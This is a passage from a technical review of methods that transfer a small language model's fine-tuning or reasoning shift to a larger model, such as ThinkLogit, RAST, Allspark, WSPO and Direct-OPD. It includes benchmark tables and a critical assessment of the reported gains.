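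With Falcon 3, a network trained on the 1B model made the 7B and 10B models score worse on Python problems than their untuned versions. The 1B model had barely improved at coding during training, and Chijiwa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned nothing useful and only added noise. The method did improve coding for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

They also tried a penalty that pushes the network to score all tokens more evenly. This made the network less accurate on its own, but the combination with a base model did not get worse and sometimes improved. The best penalty strength varied with the task and the models, so they don't yet consider the penalty practical.

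The speed gain depends on the sizes of the models:

| Time per token, milliseconds | Large base alone | Emulated fine-tuning | Portable Reward Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

In the first case, the overhead falls from 13.8 milliseconds to 1.8. Dropping one of two equally large models should only halve the overhead, so some of the gain probably comes from how the software ran the models. In the second case, the difference of 1.7 milliseconds is about as large as the variation between measurements.

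Chijiwa and colleagues measured memory only for image classifiers, where the new method used between 7% and 18% less than emulated fine-tuning. For language models, we can estimate the saving from the size of the weights. At 16-bit precision, a 13B model and two 7B models take 54 GB, while a 13B model and one 7B model take 40 GB. Training takes somewhat more time and memory than ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen base model also has to run. In the two image models they timed, each training step took 21% and 30% longer, but memory use rose by about 2%.

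## Transferring long reasoning while text is generated

In the earlier experiments, the borrowed shift mostly changed style, answer format and the tendency to answer at all. The difference between a reasoning model and its base model is harder to transfer, because a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, checks its intermediate results, and goes back when an approach fails. The shift has to start those checks at the right moments in a long solution, and the large model has to use them well.

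### How one word can redirect a solution

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried this with the proxy-tuning formula and called the method ThinkLogit. A small reasoning model $S$, which we can call the guide, and its untuned version $S_0$ steer a large model $L$ that has not learned to reason at length:

$$\tilde\ell = \ell_L + \alpha\,(\ell_S - \ell_{S_0})$$

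The strength $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments.

In their illustration, the large model is about to continue its solution with "Now" or "We", and the shift makes "Wait" the most likely token instead. Suppose the large model's logits are 3.0 for "Now", 2.5 for "We" and 0.5 for "Wait", which gives "Wait" a probability of 5%. If tuning raised the small model's logit for "Wait" by 3 and left the other two unchanged, adding that shift to the large model's logits raises the probability of "Wait" to 51%.

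Once the program has sampled "Wait", every later prediction depends on it. In ordinary text, the word usually comes before an objection or a correction, so the large model becomes more likely to generate text that looks for a mistake. This check relies mostly on the large model's own knowledge of mathematics.

Small changes in probability also add up over a long solution. If a check could begin at any of ten places, raising the chance at each from 1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one check from 10% to 65%.

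This account assumes that the large model can already carry out a check once something starts it. The Alibaba team's token-swapping experiments support that assumption, and so does *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025). In that study, a base model continued solutions whose opening tokens came from a model with only the main component of the change from reinforcement learning. The base model performed significantly better, which suggests that a few critical tokens can start reasoning that it could already follow.

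### Results on six benchmarks

The target was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. The guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model 21 times smaller that DeepSeek had trained on long solutions written by its reasoning model R1. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. Each score is the average accuracy over eight answers per question. The last two columns show 32B models that were tuned directly, s1.1-32B on 1,000 long solutions and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800,000.

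| Test | 1.5B guide | 32B target | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
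| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

ThinkLogit beat both the target and the guide on all six tests. Choosing the better of those two models for each test would give an average of 37.5, so combining them added about 5 points. ThinkLogit closed 30% of the gap between the target and R1-Distill-32B and 45% of the gap between the target and s1.1-32B.

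The comparison with s1.1-32B weakens the case for ThinkLogit because s1.1-32B was trained on only 1,000 examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on just 29 of R1's solutions recovered substantial reasoning performance in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, while the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. This supports the idea that the large model already has most of the ability. Anyone who can train the 32B model would probably do better to train it briefly than to use ThinkLogit. ThinkLogit is more useful when the model is too large to train or when its owner reveals only its logits.

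The gain over the target can be misleading, as it is on AIME 2025. ThinkLogit more than doubled the 32B target's score, from 8.3% to 19.2%, but the 1.5B guide scored 18.8% alone. Over eight attempts at each of 30 problems, ThinkLogit gave 46 correct answers and the guide gave 45. The target added almost nothing here, and a user would have been better off running the guide alone. On LiveCodeBench and GPQA, the target was clearly stronger than the guide, and ThinkLogit improved on the target by 5 or 6 points.

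All the models had to finish within 8,192 tokens. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from July 2025, ThinkLogit's answers on AIME 2025 averaged 5,977 tokens, so many probably reached the limit. A higher limit would probably raise the scores of every model that writes long solutions, including the guide and the directly tuned models, so the share of the gap closed might rise or fall.

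Running three models one after another reduced speed by about 25%, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second, and ThinkLogit's answers are also longer. The target alone averaged only 1,103 tokens on AIME 2025, so at these speeds a typical ThinkLogit answer would take about seven times as long to generate. Most of the extra time comes from the long reasoning, which a directly tuned model also has to generate.

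### Whether longer text explains the gain

A model might do better simply because it writes more. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried budget forcing, which replaces the token that ends an answer with a word such as "Wait", so that the model has to continue. In the first version's figures, accuracy fell from 8.3% to 7.1% on AIME 2025, where answers grew to 8,003 tokens, and from 57.2% to 49.1% on AMC 2023. The model often repeated its conclusion in a loop.

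So inserting the word "Wait" isn't enough. Budget forcing inserts it wherever the model would otherwise stop, while the guide's shift makes it more likely at points where a model trained to reason would recheck the last step. The shift also continues to affect the text that follows. The final version of the paper runs the budget-forcing baseline on the instruction-tuned 32B model because the base model produced poor text when forced to continue.

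Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also made the answers longer and less accurate. This rules out one easy alternative, though a single example is a weak form of prompting.

Zhang and colleagues also counted words that accompany three kinds of reasoning: trying another approach, going back, and checking. ThinkLogit often used these words, which were rare in the target's output. Since the lists include "but", "again" and "back", the counts mainly confirm a change of style. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that some of the checks worked.

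Other checks failed. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. ThinkLogit correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 among the losing positions. This mistake obscured a pattern that repeats every five tokens, so ThinkLogit abandoned the pattern and went through the positions one at a time. In a geometry problem, it set up the equations correctly but missed the idea needed to finish, and rederived the same condition in different words for over 1,000 tokens of text. In a third problem, it found a contradiction but reread the question instead of dropping the assumption that had caused it. The shift had transferred the habit of questioning earlier work, but this helps only if the model can tell which step to question.

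The method was also rather sensitive to its settings. In the first version of the paper, applying the shift from the first token caused repetitive text, so Zhang and colleagues let the large model write 100 tokens unguided. Without this warm-up, accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 62.2% to 50.9%, below that of the target model alone. Changing the strength of the shift from 1 to 0.5 gave 36.6%, and changing it to 1.5 gave 41.9%. The final version has the same AIME and AMC scores but doesn't mention the warm-up, so someone trying to reproduce them could easily miss it.

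### Training the guide to correct the target

The guide learned to continue its own solutions, but in ThinkLogit it has to steer a different model with different strengths. ThinkLogit-DPO trains the guide further on two kinds of preference pair:

- The target's correct short solution is preferable to the guide's incorrect long one. This discourages the guide from overriding the target when the target is right.
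- The guide's correct long solution is preferable to the target's incorrect short one. This strengthens the guide where it can fix the target's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem from each model on the harder part of the MATH training set and formed about 55,000 pairs. They trained the guide on 10,000 of these pairs, using LoRA with 78 million trainable weights. The 32B model generated solutions for the pairs but was not trained.

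The average over the four mathematics tests rose from 39.8% to 41.5%. The score on code fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, still above the target's 48.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training pairs, which came only from mathematics. If so, a developer would need pairs from every subject the model has to handle, which would make reusing an existing small model less appealing.

They also tested variants on AMC 2023. Training the guide on only the first kind of pair gave 51.9%, on only the second kind 57.2%, and on the mixture 63.7%. Using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the guide itself gave 58.8%. Training the guide on the target's correct solutions, without preference pairs, gave 44.7%, perhaps because those solutions taught it to write short answers again.

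For a user, the relevant baseline is the original guide, which reached 62.2% without any of this training. Most of the variants scored lower, and the best one scored 1.5 points higher. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so that gain amounts to five more correct answers in 320 attempts. The variants show that further training can easily make a guide worse, but they are weak evidence that the right training improves it.

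### Guides from another model family

The same Qwen guide also steered three instruction-tuned models from other developers: Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B. Their vocabularies differ from Qwen's, so Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the one with the closest spelling. They measured closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. For example, if "recheck" has no exact counterpart, it might pair with "check", which is two deletions away.

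This matching happens once, before generation, and adds no delay. The distortion that Hayase and colleagues warn of may matter less than usual for long reasoning, because the tokens whose probabilities are most important to shift, such as "Wait" and "check", are common enough to have exact counterparts in most vocabularies.

All three targets improved on MATH-500, and EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't compare these results with directly tuned versions of the targets, so it's unknown how much of the gap to direct tuning the transfer closed.

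### Emulating reinforcement learning

R1-Distill learned from written solutions, but Zhang and colleagues also tested two guides trained by reinforcement learning, which is even more expensive for a large model. One was trained from a small base model and steered the 32B base model. The other, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was trained from R1-Distill-1.5B and steered R1-Distill-32B, which could already reason at length. DeepScaleR-1.5B differs from R1-Distill-1.5B only in its reinforcement learning, so the shift between them contained only the effect of that training.

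| Target | Test | Guide alone | Target alone | ThinkLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| 32B base | AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME 2025 | 23.8 | 35.0 | 37.9 |

The gains of 1.7 to 2.9 points correspond to four to seven extra correct answers in 240 attempts. All four scores rose, but none of the gains is convincing alone. In the second pair, the same training had raised the small model by 13.8 points on AIME 2024 and 5.0 on AIME 2025, so the large model gained only an eighth as much on AIME 2024. The first version of the paper also reports that the base target's accuracy didn't change on AMC 2023 and rose from 50.8% to 61.1% on a set of harder MATH problems.

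*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question with better comparisons. It used the same formula within the Qwen2.5 family, which has public models trained in the same way by reinforcement learning at 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B. It could therefore vary the size of the small pair and compare each combination with a directly trained 32B model.

They first fed 50 of that model's solutions to the 32B base model. At 95.2% of positions, the base model's most probable token was the one the trained model had written. The disagreements were mainly at tokens that began a check, backtracking or a new approach. Adding the shift raised agreement to 96.4%. This removed only about a quarter of the disagreements but recovered much more than a quarter of the gain in accuracy, which is possible because a correct solution doesn't have to match the trained model's word for word.

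The table gives the share of the gap closed at 32B, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. The middle column and the 1.5B result were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Small pair | Small trained model alone | 32B base with shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | not reported | 27% |
| 7B | 30% | 63% |
| 14B | 65% | 85% |

The published figures would give 36% for the 1.5B pair because they include a recovery of 84.1% on the Minerva test, but the accuracies for that test give a recovery of 32.5%. The 1.5B pair was also at a disadvantage because its trained version had learned with a different prompt from the larger models.

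The 85% is less impressive given that the 14B model alone reaches 65%. The 7B pair demonstrates transfer better, because its trained model alone closes 30% of the gap and the shift from the same pair more than doubles that. However, the base model's starting point is uncertain, since its scores come from a single run and it solved only one of 30 problems on AIME 2024.

A larger pair seems to help ThinkLogit by about the same amount. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the 1.5B guide closed about 25% of the gap to R1-Distill-32B. When Zhang and colleagues used a 7B guide instead, accuracy reached 35.8% on AIME and 69.9% on AMC, closing 68% and 64% of the gap, respectively. They don't report how well the 7B guide does by itself, so some of the improvement may come from skill the guide has without the large model.

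Ouyang and colleagues also tested the approach's assumption that tuning changes a small model the way it would change a large one. They measured how similar the shifts of different pairs were, token by token, on the same solutions. Small pairs whose shifts were more similar to the large pair's recovered more of the gain. This agrees with the theory of emulated fine-tuning, in which transfer is exact when the shifts are equal up to a constant. It also helps explain why larger pairs work better.

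On the AMC problems, the 14B pair in Ouyang and colleagues' study lengthened the 32B model's solutions from 783 to 864 tokens, while ThinkLogit lengthened them from 835 to 4,343. Ouyang and colleagues mainly transferred better decisions within solutions of ordinary length, whereas ThinkLogit's R1-based guide also changed how the solutions were organised.

The two transfer papers recovered similar shares of the gain with model pairs of similar size, so in their results the size of the pair seems to matter more than the kind of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), however, gives a reason to expect the effects of reinforcement learning to transfer more easily than those of training on another model's solutions. It tries to rebuild reasoning models by steering their base models with vectors for different categories of reasoning. This recovered about 76%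 of the gain for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but far less for models trained on another model's solutions. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while training on solutions also changes the abilities.

In other tests, Ouyang and colleagues used an 8B pair to steer Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on arithmetic word problems and from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500. The 8B model had trained on problems from those two sources, and accuracy on the other four test sets rose by only 1 to 4 points. A 7B pair raised a 14B Qwen model's average score on three coding tests from 62.1% to 66.5%.

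Both studies also tested repeated attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit did better with four attempts than the target did with 16. Ouyang and colleagues found that the 32B base model with the 14B shift matched or beat the directly trained 32B model on all six sets. They suggest that combining several models gives more varied solutions.

### Taking turns in text

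*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) transfers reasoning without logits. A small model and a large one take turns writing passages of a single solution, and the large model gives the final answer. Since they exchange only text, their vocabularies don't have to match.

The small model, called the teacher, learns this role without the large model:

1. Two copies of the small model take turns extending a solution. One copy is the teacher, and the other, its partner, has frozen weights.
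2. The partner writes the final answer, which earns a reward if it is correct.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher, using only the passages it wrote.
4. For use, a larger model replaces the partner, and no further training takes place.

A passage is therefore good if it makes the partner more likely to finish correctly, even if it doesn't solve the problem itself. In one geometry problem, Qwen3-4B alone gave 526.5 as the area of an octagon inside a square. In the joint solution, a 1.7B teacher generated the step of treating the octagon as the square with its corners cut off, and the larger model then computed the correct area, 567.

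Text also passes on the small model's mistakes, including those that subtraction would remove from a shift. In a programming task that Qwen3-4B could solve alone, the teacher wrote a misaligned list of number words. The larger model copied the list, so its program printed "eighty-nine" for 99.

The first tests used 128 mathematics questions and 128 logic questions, with one answer to each:

| System | Mathematics | Logic |
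|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| With an untrained 1.7B teacher | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| With a 1.7B teacher from ordinary reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| With an Allspark 1.7B teacher | 96.1 | 82.8 |

With the Allspark teacher, the 4B model answered one fewer mathematics question and two more logic questions correctly than it did alone, which is no real improvement. In the controls, taking turns with an untrained small model made results worse, and a teacher trained to solve problems alone made the mathematics results worse still. Training the teacher for the joint task removed this harm. Liang and colleagues used the same questions to choose the teacher's best checkpoint, so even this result may be slightly overstated.

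The larger experiment used 96 tasks from the public training set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles on coloured grids. The teacher was Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights, and the larger model was the same lab's Inkling, which has 975 billion. With three attempts per task, the best score rose from 78.1% for Inkling alone to 81.6%.

An earlier checkpoint of the teacher, from before its training, helps to interpret this. With one attempt per task, Inkling scored 75.0% alone, 66.7% with the untrained teacher and 76.0% with the trained one. Sharing the solution with a weaker model lowered the score by about 8 points and training that model raised it by about 9, so the net gain was one task out of 96. With Inkling-Small, which was no stronger than the teacher, the untrained teacher made no difference and the trained one added 10 points.

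Accuracy rose when the same teacher worked with models from other developers. The gain was 11.5 points for Kimi K2.6, and for Nemotron 3 Ultra it was 17.7 points at medium thinking and 5.2 at full thinking. These are the largest gains, but the comparison favours Allspark. When the joint solution reached its length limit, the program ended it and prompted for an answer, whereas a model working alone got no such prompt and had to finish within its allowance. Liang and colleagues don't report results with an untrained teacher for these models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the procedure.

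Allspark avoids generating solutions with the large model during training, but makes each answer more expensive. At the same thinking setting, the estimated cost was 1.42 to 1.82 times that of Inkling alone. With Kimi, the joint solutions cost 21% more despite having 7.7% fewer tokens, because each model has to process the text the other generates. Liang and colleagues did not train Inkling directly by reinforcement learning on these puzzles, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the teacher.

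## Training a large model on a small model's fine-tuning shift

Most of the methods so far run small models alongside the large one for every answer. A developer who can change the large model's weights can train it on the shift instead, and the trained model generates text at its normal speed.

Three methods of this kind, published between 2024 and 2026, aim at the same distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{goal}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}^{\text{large}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}\right)^{k}$$

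Here "start" is the large model when training begins, and "before" and "after" are the small model before and after the fine-tuning to be transferred. With $k=1$, this is the whole-answer formula of emulated fine-tuning. The methods differ in the text they train on and in the size of $k$, and both matter a good deal.

### Matching the shift on a fixed set of answers

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, or WSPO, start from a collection of prompts and answers. The two small models score each answer, and the large model learns to change its own log-probability for that answer by a matching amount. The loss for an answer of $|y|$ tokens is

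$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi^{\text{large}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}^{\text{large}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength, with $k = 1/\gamma$. If tuning doubled the small model's probability of an answer, the large model learns to double its own probability of that answer with $\gamma = 1$, quadruple it with $\gamma = 0.5$, and multiply it by about 1,000 with $\gamma = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments.

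The loss leaves out the constant that makes the goal's probabilities sum to 1. This constant depends only on the three frozen models, so training can't change it, although Zhu and colleagues argue that training brings it close to 1. The loss is therefore an approximation, and its error varies from prompt to prompt.

The simplest experiment uses a known reward, which is 0 if a summary's length is between 20 and 30 and −1 otherwise. Qwen2-1.5B learned this range through reinforcement learning, and WSPO transferred the resulting shift to the 7B base model. The 7B model then kept to the range about as reliably as a 7B model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

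For general instruction following, Zhu and colleagues tuned the small models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 preference comparisons. As a control, they also ran DPO directly on the large models. The table gives win rates against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Large model | Small model, before and after DPO | Large model at start | DPO on large model | WSPO |
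|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, supervised tuning only | 0.9, 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 2.4, 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.6, 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

In the Llama row, DPO made the 1B model slightly worse on this test, yet its shift improved the 8B model by almost 9 points. DPO didn't improve a 0.5B Qwen2 model either, but that model still raised Qwen2 7B Instruct's score to 45.0. The Tulu pair gave a similar result in weak-to-strong search.

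WSPO outperforms direct DPO by so much that the control is suspect. DPO did not improve either instruction-tuned model on this test, even though Zhu and colleagues tried six strengths on the Qwen model, so the share of the gap closed isn't meaningful here. They say they can't explain why transfer amplifies the small model's improvement. The tenfold multiplier is an obvious possible cause, and one of their experiments partly tests it by applying the shift from the 7B model's DPO training to that same 7B model. Under a different judge, DPO scored 11.2. WSPO scored 10.9 with $\gamma=1$, which should roughly match DPO, and 15.3 with $\gamma=0.1$. Using the shift from the 1.5B pair, also with $\gamma=0.1$, it scored 27.7.

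Amplification helps, but it explains only about 4 of the 16 points by which the transferred model beat DPO. The rest is hard to interpret because DPO may have moved the 1.5B model further from its starting point than it moved the 7B model, in which case the same $\gamma$ would have a stronger effect.

The answers in the training set matter less than one might expect because they are used only as points at which to measure the shift. Training on answers people had rejected still raised Qwen2 7B Instruct's score from 34.4 to 40.3, about half the gain from training on preferred answers. The model also retained its knowledge, with its MMLU score falling only from 69.9 to 69.4 and its arithmetic score unchanged.

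In one attempt, applying the whole shift from the 1.5B base model to its instruction-tuned version raised the 7B base model's score only from 7.7 to 9.3. Zhu and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning supplies knowledge the shift doesn't carry. Another possible reason for the small gain is that fixed answers contain little of the text the large model will produce itself, a mismatch that matters more when the model's behaviour has to change a lot.

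### Why imitating a small model can backfire

On-policy distillation solves the problem of fixed answers, since the student trains on its own text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the obvious approach, using the small tuned model as the teacher, can go wrong. The student was R1-Distill-7B, and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made from R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

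On AIME 2024, the student started at 56.7% and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. Training it instead on the shift from R1-Distill-1.5B, the teacher's earlier version, to JustRL-1.5B raised its score to 63.1%. The two runs differed only in whether the earlier version was subtracted.

JustRL-1.5B can be an effective teacher for a weaker student. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, used it to train R1-Distill-1.5B, the model JustRL-1.5B came from. The student's average accuracy on the 2024 to 2026 AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. Plain imitation moves a student towards the teacher's level, so it helps only if the student starts below that level.

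Even then, training may add no new abilities. Given enough attempts, the untrained student in Cui and colleagues' study could solve 73 of the problems. After training, it solved 65, all of them among the 73, but its chance of getting each one right on the first attempt improved.

### Rewarding the student's own tokens

Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, uses the shift as a reward while the large model writes. In its ideal form, it maximises

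$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}\right] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}^{\text{large}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

This is the KL-penalised problem from the derivation of emulated fine-tuning, with the shift replacing the reward. Its solution is therefore the distribution at the start of the section with $k=1/\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the student closer to its starting point.

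The result is sensitive to $\alpha$. In the earlier illustration, ThinkLogit raised the probability of "Wait" from 5% to 51%. The ideal student also gives it 51% with $\alpha=1$, but 19% with $\alpha=2$ and 95% with $\alpha=0.5$.

Training works through the text one token at a time:

1. The student writes a solution of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. At each position, the program takes the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability.
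3. Both small models score those 16 tokens, and the difference in log-probability is each token's reward.
4. The program multiplies each reward by the student's probability for the token, and adjusts the student to make tokens with positive results more likely and tokens with negative results less likely.
5. The KL penalty pulls the student back towards its starting point.

Using all 16 candidates gives a steadier signal than using only the token the student sampled. The restriction to these candidates also keeps the student from learning tokens it would almost never produce, which is a drawback when the solution requires one of them. The program never uses a correct answer, so nobody has to check whether the solution is right.

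Direct-OPD rewards each token only for its own shift, not for later shifts. It therefore has the same flaw as token-by-token reweighting, and in practice it trains the large model towards something closer to the proxy-tuned model than to the whole-answer formula.

Feng and colleagues call the shift mathematically equivalent to the reward that trained the small model. That argument assumes a KL penalty in the small model's training, but they set the penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs. The shift is still the tuned model's implicit reward, as it is for any tuned model. However, it reflects when training stopped as well as what the grader rewarded, which affects how to choose $\alpha$ in practice.

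### Adjusting the KL penalty during training

Two small models trained on the same reward can have shifts of very different sizes if one trained for longer or was less constrained. An $\alpha$ that suits one teacher-student pair may be far too weak or too strong for another, and the right value cannot be determined from the two models in advance. Feng and colleagues found that the best fixed value differed between teacher-student pairs.

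They therefore adjust $\alpha$ by 1% at each training step. If the average reward on the student's candidate tokens is positive, $\alpha$ goes up, which restrains further increases in the reward. If the average is negative, $\alpha$ goes down, so that the student can move away from tokens that reinforcement learning made less likely. $\alpha$ always stays between 0.5 and 2.5.

This is an unusual way to use a reward, since it holds the student back when the reward is high. Feng and colleagues justify it with their tests of fixed values, in which a higher average reward went with better accuracy for some pairs and worse for others. With the adjustment, the average reward moved towards zero after an early correction. The student can still learn when the average is near zero, because the shift can favour some of the 16 candidates over others.

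### Results with 1.5B teachers

In the JustRL pair, reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5B model's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. The second pair, Nemotron-1.5B and QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, came from a different training pipeline, and scores rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. Each student score below is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

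| Pair | Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| QuestA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

All ten scores rose. The two starting scores for R1-Distill-7B differ by up to one point, which gives some idea of the noise, and most of the gains are well above that. The gains may still be slightly overstated, because Feng and colleagues compared response lengths and KL strengths on the same two sets of problems.

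Only two of the students, Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B with the JustRL pair, were stronger than their teacher. Qwen3-1.7B, which gained the most, was about the same size as both teachers and started below them. With the QuestA pair, both students also finished below the teacher, so running the 1.5B teacher itself would have given better results.

Qwen3-4B came from a different developer than the JustRL teacher, and its starting score was 21 points above the teacher's, but it still gained 5.1 and 3.2 points. These gains are much smaller than the 22.8 and 13.5 points that the teacher gained from reinforcement learning, but plain imitation of the teacher would not have helped a student that already scored higher.

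To check that the students weren't indirectly imitating the teacher, Feng and colleagues counted how many of each student's top tokens were also among the teacher's. The overlap grew when R1-Distill-7B learned from the JustRL pair, which belongs to the same family. It stayed lower when the student and teacher came from different families, but those students also improved.

Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the JustRL shift for 300 steps and then on the QuestA shift for another 300. They conclude that a student can accumulate gains from separate pairs. They don't compare this with 600 steps on a single pair, so it isn't clear how much the second shift contributed beyond the extra training.

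### Compared with reinforcement learning on the target

Direct-OPD took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare its result for Qwen3-1.7B with a published reinforcement learning run on the same model that took at least a week on 32 A100s. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is fair only if someone else has already released a suitable pair.

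Their other experiment includes that cost. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, saved it every 300 steps up to step 1,500, and transferred the shift from each saved version to R1-Distill-7B. For comparison, they also trained the 7B model directly with reinforcement learning.

| Route | Reinforcement learning on 32 A100s | Transfer on 8 A100s | Total processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
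| Small model, then transfer | about 160 hours | about 4 hours | about 5,150 |
| Large model directly | about 320 hours | none | about 10,240 |

The transferred model scored higher than the directly trained one on AIME 2025 at matched steps. When compared by elapsed time, the transferred versions from step 600 onwards scored higher. The version from step 300 carried a weaker shift. In a second test, training Qwen3-1.7B with 100 steps of reinforcement learning and transferring the shift to Qwen3-4B matched direct training of the 4B model at 63.5%.

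Among the training methods, these results compare most favorably with direct tuning, closing 100% or more of the gap by the usual measure. They don't show that transfer can reach a higher maximum score, because the directly tuned 7B model might have overtaken the transferred one with a longer run or better settings. A developer who cares most about the final score would probably choose the longer run. The results do suggest that tuning the small model finds the useful changes with about half the compute.

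### Imitating a composite teacher

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (W2S-OPD; Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses imitation but changes the teacher. At each token of the student's text, the teacher is $\pi_{\text{comp}}$, the proxy-tuned combination of three frozen models, with the shift multiplied by a strength $c$. The student starts as a copy of the large model in this combination and trains to reduce the reverse KL divergence from itself to $\pi_{\text{comp}}$.

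This has the same goal as rewarding the shift. Write $\Delta$ for the small pair's difference in log-probability at some position and $q$ for the student's distribution there. Substituting the composite into the divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{comp}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}^{\text{large}}) - c\,\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta] + \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing the left side is the same as maximizing $\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta] - \frac{1}{c}D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}^{\text{large}})$. This is Direct-OPD's objective for a single token with $\alpha = 1/c$. For example, a composite with $c=2$ and a reward with $\alpha=0.5$ have the same optimal student.

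| | WSPO | Direct-OPD | W2S-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | fixed answers | student's own, up to 2,048 tokens | student's own, up to 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens scored | those in the answer | student's top 16 | composite's top 32 |
| Multiplier $k$ | $1/\gamma$, usually 10 | $1/\alpha$, from 0.4 to 2 | $c$, 1 for maths and 0.75 for code |

The choice of candidate tokens could matter. If the shift strongly promotes a token that the student ranks low, that token can still enter the composite's top 32, but Direct-OPD would leave it out.

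Yu and colleagues varied $c$. When $c$ was small, the composite hardly differed from the student, and the student learned less from it than from simply imitating the small expert. As $c$ increased, accuracy rose and then, on most tests, declined, probably because the composite had become too different from the student for the student to imitate.

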